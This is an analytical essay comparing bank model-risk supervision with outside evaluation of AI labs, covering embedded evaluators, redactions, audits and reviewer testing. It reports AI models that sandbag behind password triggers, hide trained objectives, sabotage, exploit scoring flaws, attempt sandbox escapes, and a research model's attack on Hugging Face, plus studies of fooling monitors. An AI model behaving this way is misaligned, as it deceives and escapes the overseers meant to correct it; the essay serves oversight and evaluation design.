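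Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports, only the usual redaction of confidential information. Both replies are compatible with most of the reporting. A company that decides what is confidential has little need for a right of approval, because the information it wants to protect is often the information that shows how risky a model is.

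Banks worry less about this because an examiner who leaks a bank's trade secrets commits a federal crime. Labs rely mainly on their contracts with evaluators.

### Three levels of access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic withheld.

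METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans a middle level and a basic level. At the middle level, evaluators see less but can still publish without approval. The basic level is for narrow investigations, and evaluators need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the basic level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

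In September Anthropic had named a different organisation, the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work and is to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses and check whether they behave as intended. Anthropic said at the time that the details of what evaluators could see and how they would report their findings were not yet settled.

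### What OpenAI signed in November

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for Apollo are the most detailed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them at length. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

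- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

In early October, Apollo had published four claims that it thinks every safety case must make, so it seems to have had a large say in the questions. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. For the first stage, OpenAI will supply computing power, training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour and selected models, including versions saved partway through training.

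OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI approves Apollo's staff contacts in advance, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches it, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

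METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a further test of OpenAI's monitors. Transluce may use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and the description supports his view.

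METR had asked for more than this. On 14 October it proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that its agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for assessing alignment. Apollo also argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but then accepted much less.

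Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, immediately pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed weeks earlier, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has since published data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how predictable text is to a model, which Mowshowitz took as an excellent sign. He hopes the programme will lead OpenAI to fulfil the whole pledge. Apollo's four months should end around mid-March 2027, and the terms OpenAI offers next will show whether it is moving in that direction.

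### Evaluators and examiners compared

| | Bank examiners | Embedded at Anthropic | Embedded at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | A government agency | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual members of many teams |
| Who pays | For the OCC, banks, through fees the agency sets | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment |
| What they may demand | All of the bank's records, by law | For METR, roughly what risk staff can see, with exceptions | What each agreement allows |
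| Whom they may interview | Any officer or agent, under oath if necessary | For METR, staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | For Apollo, approved contacts, and others through OpenAI |
| Who controls publication | The agency, which normally publishes nothing | METR, subject to narrow redactions; basic-level evaluators need permission | Apollo, subject to redactions and the rule on staff statements |
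| What follows a bad finding | A formal notice to correct it, then possibly an enforcement order | Whatever Anthropic decides | Whatever OpenAI decides |

Who pays an evaluator matters less than who chooses it. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it examines, but a bank can't lower its fee by arguing with an examiner. Banks have done more to weaken supervision by choosing their supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide left the OCC for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, and Congress abolished that office three years later. Every embedded evaluator has the same weakness, because the lab chooses it and can decline to renew the agreement.

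The exception for privileged documents matters because lawyers' memos about an incident are among the first things an examiner would want to read. The law that lets banks share such memos with a supervisor without waiving privilege doesn't cover METR, so Anthropic has a good legal reason to withhold them.

Outside evaluators also depend more on publication than bank examiners do. An examiner can order a correction in private, so secrecy is little hindrance. An evaluator who finds a fault has to persuade the lab or tell the public, and each redaction makes telling the public less effective.

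Some critics doubt that six METR staff are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says the bank analogy works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined process. He is right about the process, but his case is weaker on numbers. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012, and they still missed the London Whale. The bank employed roughly 260,000 people, so there was one examiner for every 4,000. Anthropic would need 24,000 employees to match that ratio, and a guess based on Jasmine Wang's estimate puts all frontier labs together at 17,000 at most.

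### The report on Anthropic's research speed

On 5 November METR published the results of 11 weeks' work on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the project is separate from the embedded evaluators and began well before them. The project is still the best example so far of what deep access can produce, and of how much of the result the public gets to see.

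METR used internal benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for automated research at a doubling, so the estimate is just below the threshold and the interval extends well to either side of it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus had said that week only that the company "may imminently meet" it.

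Readers can't check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as the right trade-off.

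His reason is serious, since a precise account of how Anthropic got faster would help rivals do the same. But redaction on this scale is new for METR's work on company-wide risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Labs will probably keep more of their answers private the more an evaluator's questions touch on how they make progress.

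### Money and access

Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for its evaluation work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Since 2002, following the collapse of Enron, US law has similarly barred the auditors of listed companies from selling those companies most kinds of consulting. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they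 report. The need for that trust is also the strongest argument against choosing his firm.

Apollo Research, which became a public benefit corporation (a company with a declared social purpose) in January 2026, removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. This rule addresses individual evaluators' conflicts of interest, but not the firm's interest in being invited back.

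METR has gone furthest to avoid depending on the labs' money. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although the labs give it free access to their models. In August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Most evaluators can't count on that kind of support, and in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says the field still lacks a viable business model.

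Even METR needs a lab's permission to investigate inside it. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by the findings. They also admitted that concern about deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced their judgment calls in drafting and redacting. Bank examiners don't have this concern, because a bank can't refuse the next examination.

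### When Anthropic must get a Risk Report reviewed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separately provides for external review of Risk Reports. Review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide whether the redactions are that heavy. The Trust may also request a review at any time, but it had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

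Anthropic requires reviewers to have significant experience with tests for dangerous AI, including the ways such tests can mislead. They should have reasons to be candid, which rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at the company. Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting the Board, and the Trust must approve them.

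The reviewers then receive a version redacted only where the law or the company's legal rights require it. They have 30 days to publish a review of the report's reasoning and the redactions in the public version. They may publish anything, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct, except confidential information.

These rules are stricter than the ones for embedded evaluators. Accenture would struggle to show that it has no financial interest in Anthropic, and a reviewer on SecureBio's terms, which require permission to publish, wouldn't satisfy the policy. The trigger is the weak part, because Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold that requires a review. Reviewers also get the report late, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, although the company says it will try to have the review finished before the Board and the Trust consider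 the report.

The rule may soon apply. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that the threshold had been met, though it based this partly on models it has yet to build. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027. If Anthropic concludes that a model in that report has crossed the threshold, and redacts the public version as heavily as it redacted METR's findings, it will have to arrange a full review.

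Anthropic has voluntarily invited reviews, and some have had an effect. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report, then issued an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same section of the August report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

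### Testing a model and examining the challenge to it

Bank examiners mostly judge a bank's validation and leave the models to the validators. Most embedded evaluators instead examine the models directly. Apollo's four claims concern OpenAI's models and whether their reasoning reveals misbehaviour. METR will search a training run for misbehaviour and may test the monitors, and Goodfire will study the models' internals. In a bank, they would be extra validators. None of these assignments covers whether an OpenAI employee had already raised a problem, or what managers did about it.

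Extra validators are valuable. In October METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. But a test can't show why a weakness was there. If nobody at the lab had thought of it, the lab needs more skilled reviewers. If an engineer reported it and a manager put it off, the lab already has skilled reviewers but doesn't listen to them. In that case, just repairing the weakness won't stop the manager from putting off the next report.

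The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack left open who had received the reported staff warnings about monitoring and why those warnings had changed nothing. OpenAI had limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, so the people with the best access to the evidence had no mandate to find out.

Examining challenge might also take less work than testing. Apollo's six people have 24 person-months in total, or six per claim. If one person needed a week to follow an objection through the files, read the reply and interview the people involved, the same team could examine about 100 objections in that time.

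OpenAI's terms would make that very difficult. The rule on employee statements does limited harm to research on models, because Apollo can often test what a researcher has told it. If an engineer says that her manager told her to drop an objection, Apollo can't test her claim. The evidence is in her memory and in company messages that Apollo can't read, and Apollo can't publish her account unless OpenAI confirms something that makes OpenAI look bad. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, which would give readers some information. But if the engineer wasn't an approved contact, the company would already know that she had come forward.

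METR is in a better position at Anthropic, where it may assess the company's practices and incidents as well as its risks. It has also seen some of the company's internal criticism before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material it received, including a draft of an internal review of the February report and answers to more than two dozen questions. If METR received the staff comments on the next Risk Report, it could choose the ten most serious objections and privately ask the staff who raised them what became of each one. Anthropic's policy does not require external reviewers to cover this.

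## Which bank safeguards transfer and which need a new design

Labs could copy bank examiners' habit of asking what happened to an objection. Banks' many other safeguards each rely on some condition. Backtesting needs outcomes that arrive soon and often, and a separate reporting line needs to reach someone senior who wants to hear bad news. A safeguard will work at a lab only if its condition holds there or the lab can redesign it to rely on something else.

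The verdicts in the table are judgements. Labs already do some of what the upper rows describe, but no lab is known to have tried the last four designs in full.

| Bank safeguard | What it relies on | Do labs meet the condition? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inventory | The company can list its models and their users | Yes, if the list includes internal models | Transfers |
| Nobody reviews their own work | Enough qualified people who did not build the model | Mostly, but not in the smallest specialties | Transfers |
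| Effort scaled to stakes | A way to rank risk before the review | Yes, but money at stake is the wrong measure | Transfers |
| Findings with an owner and a closing date | Something happens when the date passes | They easily could | Transfers |
| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board and do not run the reviews | They could hire them | Transfers |
| Pay separated from release | No single model much affects a reviewer's wealth | No, because of equity | Adapt |
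| Independent reporting lines | A senior manager and a board that protect critics | Partly | Adapt |
| Yearly revalidation | A model that stays much the same for a year | No | Adapt |
| Benchmarking | A second estimate with a known record | No | Adapt |
| Backtesting | Frequent outcomes | Only for frequent events | New design: registered predictions |
| Judging validators by their record | Events that show who was right | Rarely | New design: planted faults |
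| Hiring outside validators | A large market of independent firms | No | New design: shared reviewer pool |
| Supervisory examination | Legal power to read the files | Not in the US, partly in the EU | New design: outside reader of disagreements |

### Safeguards that transfer

A bank keeps one list of its models, including those under development and those it has recently retired. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC, each entry should give the model's purpose, its expected use, any restrictions, the people responsible, and how long its validation should last. A variant that needs its own validation gets its own entry.

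Labs can keep such a list because running a large model requires computers that the company has to allocate. They also have a stronger reason than banks to include models that no customer uses. An auditor can correctly find that a company's best-known product is well controlled and still miss a riskier research model with broader permissions, a danger that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call "portfolio blindness" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A model of that sort produced most of the activity in the attack on Hugging Face.

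A lab saves many versions of a model during training, so it needs a rule for which ones to list in its inventory. It could list any version that can reach the internet or the company's code, or that people outside the development team can run. Each entry should also record the tools, filters and monitors around the model, because changing one of these can make the model more dangerous even if the model stays the same.

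The rule that nobody reviews their own work is workable only if a lab has enough qualified people who built neither the model nor its safeguards. Labs have them for most subjects. People who had no part in building a model can still find serious gaps in an argument about it, as the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did. In the smallest specialties, a lab may have to let the builders run the tests and have an outsider check their work, as banks may do.

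Banks also put more effort into the models that matter most. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and OCC tied a model's importance to its purpose and its exposure, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio that depends on the model. A bank may simply list an unimportant model and watch for changes that would make it matter. Revenue and user numbers would be poor measures of importance for a lab, because a research model with no users can be its most dangerous one. A lab could instead rank models by what they can do, what they can access and how closely they are monitored. The research model of July 2026 would have ranked near the top, since it was given hacking tasks and had few safeguards and no monitors.

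Software companies already give each bug an owner and a deadline, so labs have the tools and habits to track written findings. They also need a consequence for missing the deadline. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the value-at-risk model on the understanding that the trading office would automate its spreadsheets, and nothing happened when it didn't. A lab could attach a restriction to the deadline. For example, if the owner hasn't fixed a fault by 1 March, the model would lose internet access that day, and a named executive would have to sign an exception to restore it.

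### Internal audit: in-house, shared or outsourced

A bank's internal auditors check, for example, that validation happened on time and that the model inventory is complete. Outside checks at the labs have concentrated on particular models. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone was checking whether labs complied with their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's yearly procedural review does some of this checking.

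Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the function.

| | In-house | Shared | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Employees under a chief audit executive | The same executive, with outside specialists on some audits | An outside firm, with a coordinator at the lab |
| Main strength | Auditors know the company and can follow repairs for years | Combines inside knowledge with outside skill and credibility | Quick to set up, with experience from other industries |
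| Main weakness | Outsiders may think the lab is marking its own homework | Unclear who answers for a finding | The lab has to share secrets widely, and the firm may sell it other services |

Gomez and colleagues prefer an in-house chief audit executive who can call in specialists. Only that executive, or a few staff, would then need to see the most sensitive material. This seems right for a lab, though they draw on practice in other industries and report no trial at an AI company. A lab could also change its arrangement later. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with outside auditors, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

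Audits can cover a model, the systems around it, such as access controls and monitors, or the company's decision-making. Model audits cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of decision-making are cheap, and their findings last longest because a company seldom changes who may approve what. That is a good reason to have auditors check whether the lab followed its process and leave model testing to the reviewers.

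A yearly audit is normal for high-risk areas. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major frontier releases are roughly 110 days apart, so a yearly audit would review about three past releases at once. That is acceptable for checking approval rules. After an incident, the lab could ask for a rapid review, which gives less certainty but takes only six to eight weeks.

### Safeguards to adapt

Equity ties a lab reviewer's pay to each release, so the lab could pay reviewers mostly in cash. It could also keep product managers out of their appraisals. Paying in cash would lose some candidates who want to share in the company's growth, although people who take the job for the mission may mind less. Rewarding reviewers for the number of findings would encourage trivial ones, so it would be better to reward them for catching planted faults and for the accuracy of their registered predictions.

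Examiners back up the reporting lines that protect a bank's validators. A lab has no examiner, so its board committee needs a larger role in protecting reviewers. The committee could approve the appointment, pay and dismissal of the head of review, and require written reasons before the company dismisses any reviewer. The head of review could also be able to restrict a model until the chief executive overrules the decision in writing. Formal independence makes it harder to remove a reviewer for being thorough, though it doesn't ensure that reviewers are thorough.

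A yearly review is too slow for a lab, so changes have to trigger reviews. Brundage and colleagues propose deep periodic checks of slow-moving things such as company culture, a review after each release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of settings that change daily. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them no longer held. For example, approval of a model without internet access would end when it gained access. Apollo Research would start earlier, with outsiders examining the training run, including saved versions of the model, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs.

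Labs have no proven second estimate of catastrophic risk to use as a benchmark, but they can use a second set of tests. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's public models (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). The tests covered behaviors including flattery of users, self-preservation and helping with misuse. If two labs' tests disagree about the same model, at least one has missed something or measured something else, and a reviewer can find out which. Agreement is weaker evidence that the tests are right. Because the exercise covered only public models, a swap on the same terms would not have included the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

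### Registered predictions

Labs can score forecasts of frequent events, but nobody can score a statement such as "the risk is very low". With registered predictions, staff would have to write down, before release, a claim that could turn out to be wrong. This proposal has only partial precedent in banking. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to set accuracy targets and standards for acceptable errors. For models with long forecast horizons, they also wanted "early warning" measures that start soon after a model goes into use.

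It could work like this:

1. The owner of each safety claim names events that would be more likely if the claim were false, and gives each a probability and a date.
2. The reviewer gives her own probabilities without seeing the owner's.
3. Internal audit records both sets before the release.
4. On the date, someone who made neither forecast establishes what happened.
5. Internal audit scores both people and gives the results to the executives who decide on releases.

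The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, is a suitable scoring rule. If a forecaster assigns probability p to an event, her score is (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If she believes the probability is q, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = q, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

Suppose an owner gives each of a series of safeguards a 10% chance of failing its next test, and the reviewer correctly gives each a 30% chance. If the tests are independent, the reviewer will have the better score about 81% of the time after 25 tests and about 92% after 50. A lab with 25 safety claims could reach 50 predictions in one round by attaching two to each claim.

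The main weakness of registered predictions is that they work only for events that happen often enough to score. A reviewer who forecasts sandbox escapes well may be no better than anyone else at judging the risk of a pandemic. Predictions about incidents also give the owner a reason not to look for incidents, so the lab should decide in advance how thoroughly the person counting them will search.

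### Testing reviewers with planted faults

If real faults are rarely discovered, a lab can test its reviewers by planting faults and measuring how many they find. Airports do something similar when they show baggage screeners fake images of weapons.

Researchers have already tried this with whole models. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams audited a model trained to exploit flaws in how its developers scored it and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few for a useful estimate of the true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The teams also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

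Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with conversations demonstrating it, and then trained the model not to confess, also in two ways. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

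Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another AI write many varied text openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. The way the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, and tools that helped on easy models often lowered the success rate on hard ones. A lab that tested its reviewers on a single type of planted fault could therefore raise or lower their score considerably by its choice of fault.

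The investigator sometimes had the evidence but misread it. One model grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and a tool's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Extra access would not have prevented this mistake.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the reviewers' job harder by adding decoys. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, one team prepared five models. Some sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others were harmless decoys with odd habits, such as switching languages. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to tell them apart, then another 80 in which it could also retrain the models. To win, it had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each model that did it and no more than 50% to each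 harmless one, and give understandable evidence for every accusation.

The reviewers misjudged most of the models and often accused harmless ones. Including harmless decoys revealed this, since a team that flagged every model would otherwise have scored perfectly. When the researchers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, it showed its full ability every time. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying which models were sandbagging.

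Anthropic has tested its own reviews in this way. Its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an automated agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's pre-release audit on five models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared both harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, though, so the result is little evidence of whether the audit would catch a model that does.

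A lab could turn these experiments into a routine:

1. Internal audit prepares the faults. Some are models with hidden behaviours. Others are errors in a safety report, such as a test that reuses training examples or a monitor that doesn't cover one kind of run.
2. A member of the board committee keeps a sealed list of them.
3. The auditors mix the faulty files with sound ones. Reviewers know that this happens but not when.
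4. The reviewers write up their findings as usual.
5. The auditors reveal the faults before anyone makes a decision based on the file, and count hits, misses and false alarms.

Errors in reports are much easier to plant than hidden behaviours, and they test whether a reviewer can assess an argument. But a lab's reviewers would have to catch 29 planted errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of them.

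The main weakness of planting faults is that somebody has to think of them first. Planted behaviours may also differ from those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their planted behaviours are easier to find than accidental ones, because narrow training leaves readable traces inside a model, while Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder to find. Even a reviewer who catches every planted fault may therefore miss real ones, though missing most planted faults clearly shows that a reviewer is not ready.

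### A reviewer pool shared across labs

When AI labs lack a specialist, they have few outside firms to choose from, and an evaluator that depends on two or three customers can't easily risk offending one of them. In a shared pool, the reviewers would work for a separate body that all the labs fund.

Each lab would contribute to the reviewer pool according to its size but would not choose its reviewers. When a lab needed a reviewer, the pool would draw a name at random from the qualified people without a conflict of interest, and the lab could object only by stating such a conflict. The reviewer would work on the lab's own computers and report to both the lab's board committee and the pool. The pool would decide which reviewers to keep and promote.

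Some parts of this already exist, such as Apollo Research's rule against financial conflicts of interest, and others have serious backers. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms, and a programme to accredit auditors. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of listed US companies.

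Trade secrets are the main obstacle to moving reviewers between labs, because a reviewer who has worked at several labs knows what each is doing. Waiting periods would help, but they would keep scarce reviewers from working. If five labs each needed ten reviewers, and every reviewer had to wait as long as she had served before moving to the next lab, keeping 50 at work would take a pool of 100 people, about a sixth of the technical safety staff counted worldwide in 2025. A more realistic start would be subjects in which labs have little commercial advantage to protect, such as biological weapons.

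### Levels of assurance

Outside reviewers' conclusions will depend on what a lab lets them see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a quick check from a thorough one.

| Level | Time and access | What it would still miss | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, with much taken on the company's word | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
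| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, decision records, staff interviews, some access to model internals | Problems in areas nobody sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Years; any system or decision, and internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs | Methods of evasion nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

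The costs are loose estimates, and the last two dates depended on heavy investment soon after the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

A plain label would help keep readers from assuming that a month of tests had covered a whole company. Real arrangements don't fit neatly into one level, though. OpenAI's agreement gives Apollo training data and saved versions of models, which goes well beyond AAL-1. But auditors at AAL-2 also interview staff in several departments to compare policy with practice, and OpenAI decides which of its employees Apollo may approach. A label should therefore give separate levels for technical access and access to people.

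### An outside reader of internal disagreement

The access Brundage and colleagues describe for AAL-2 includes records of decisions and of problems staff escalated to managers. A lab could appoint someone just to read those records while the embedded evaluators evaluate the models.

1. The lab logs every written objection to a safety claim, with its date, the manager's reply and the decision.
2. The reader picks the most serious objections and a random sample of the rest.
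3. She traces each one to a change in the model or its safeguards, to a reasoned refusal, or to nothing.
4. She interviews the people who objected, in private.
5. She gives the board the full account and publishes only the numbers, for example that managers had answered 31 of 40 objections, refused six without giving a reason and ignored three.

Numbers like these reveal no trade secrets, so the lab would have little excuse to redact them. The reader also needs to know how many objections never reached the log. She could ask a random sample of staff to each describe an objection they had raised in the past year. If they describe 15 and the log contains nine of them, the log probably holds around 60% of all objections, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about a third to over 80%.

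This design is weakest if fear of lawsuits stops staff from writing things down. The lab would also have a legal reason to withhold privileged documents from the reader. If it refuses her a file without good reason, she can at least assume the worst about its contents, as Brundage and colleagues recommend to auditors in that position.

### One safety claim from start to finish

In this hypothetical example, a lab wants to let a new research model work on the lab's code for days at a time. The head of monitoring claims that if the model tries to leave its sandbox, the monitors will alert the security team within an hour at least 90% of the time.

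In January, the team enters the model in the inventory. The model has no customers, but it can access company code, so the lab puts it in the highest risk class. The head of monitoring writes a one-page claim sheet, citing as evidence that the monitors caught 57 of 60 staged escapes. He also lists the changes that would void the claim, such as giving the model a new tool.

The head of review assigns a reviewer who worked on neither the model nor the monitors and who found 11 of 13 planted faults in an earlier round. The reviewer learns that the developers used 40 of the 60 staged escapes to tune the monitors, so she asks a colleague to stage 40 new ones. The monitors catch 29. If their true catch rate were 90%, they would catch 29 or fewer less than once in 500 such tests.

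She writes a finding that the monitors miss escapes a model spreads over several sessions. The head of monitoring has to fix this by 28 February, and until then the model works without internet access. She also wants to keep the model away from company code. The chief executive refuses because that would delay other safety work, and he records his reasons in the log beside her objection.

On 27 February the monitors catch 38 of another 40 new escapes. If they caught only 80% of escapes on average, the chance of catching at least 38 would be below 1%, so the lab closes the finding and lifts the restriction. Before it does, both sides register a forecast of the share of real attempts the monitors will catch in time from March to May. He predicts 95% and she predicts 80%.

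By the end of May, a member of the incident team has found 24 attempts, and the monitors raised the alarm in time for 19 of them. That result is about 39 times as likely under her forecast as under his. The true share caught in time may be even lower, since the 24 include only the attempts that somebody noticed. The lab reopens the finding. In June, the outside reader happens to draw the objection about company code. She reports to the board that the chief executive answered it within two days, and that his answer assumed the monitors would work.

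| Document | Who writes it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | The model's team | Head of review, internal audit |
| Claim sheet | Owner of the claim | Reviewer |
| Review report | Reviewer | Executives who decide |
| Finding with closing date | Reviewer | Owner, internal audit |
| Objection and reply | Reviewer and chief executive | Board, outside reader |
| Sealed forecasts and scores | Both sides; internal audit adds the scores | Executives, board |
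| Reader's report | Outside reader | Board; the public sees the numbers |

The process corrected an overconfident claim about something that happens a few times a month, but it did not estimate the harm an unnoticed escape could do. The reviewers would still have to judge an argument to assess that harm.

### The paperwork objection

Critics could say, with good evidence, that a lab that copies banks will end up with complete files and no real criticism. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but it left known security holes open until attackers used them. Boeing had written procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits found that staff systematically failed to follow them. Gomez and colleagues use both cases to argue that an auditor who reads only documents can confirm that a policy exists but not that it works.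 Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could become "a checkbox exercise".

Paperwork also takes time from a small team. If documenting one claim takes 30 staff hours and a lab reviews 60 such claims a year, the work takes 1,800 hours, about one full-time job. A team of 40 could absorb that, but the hours would come from the few people who understand the hardest tests. Staff who spend their days filling in forms may also stop looking for problems the forms don't mention.

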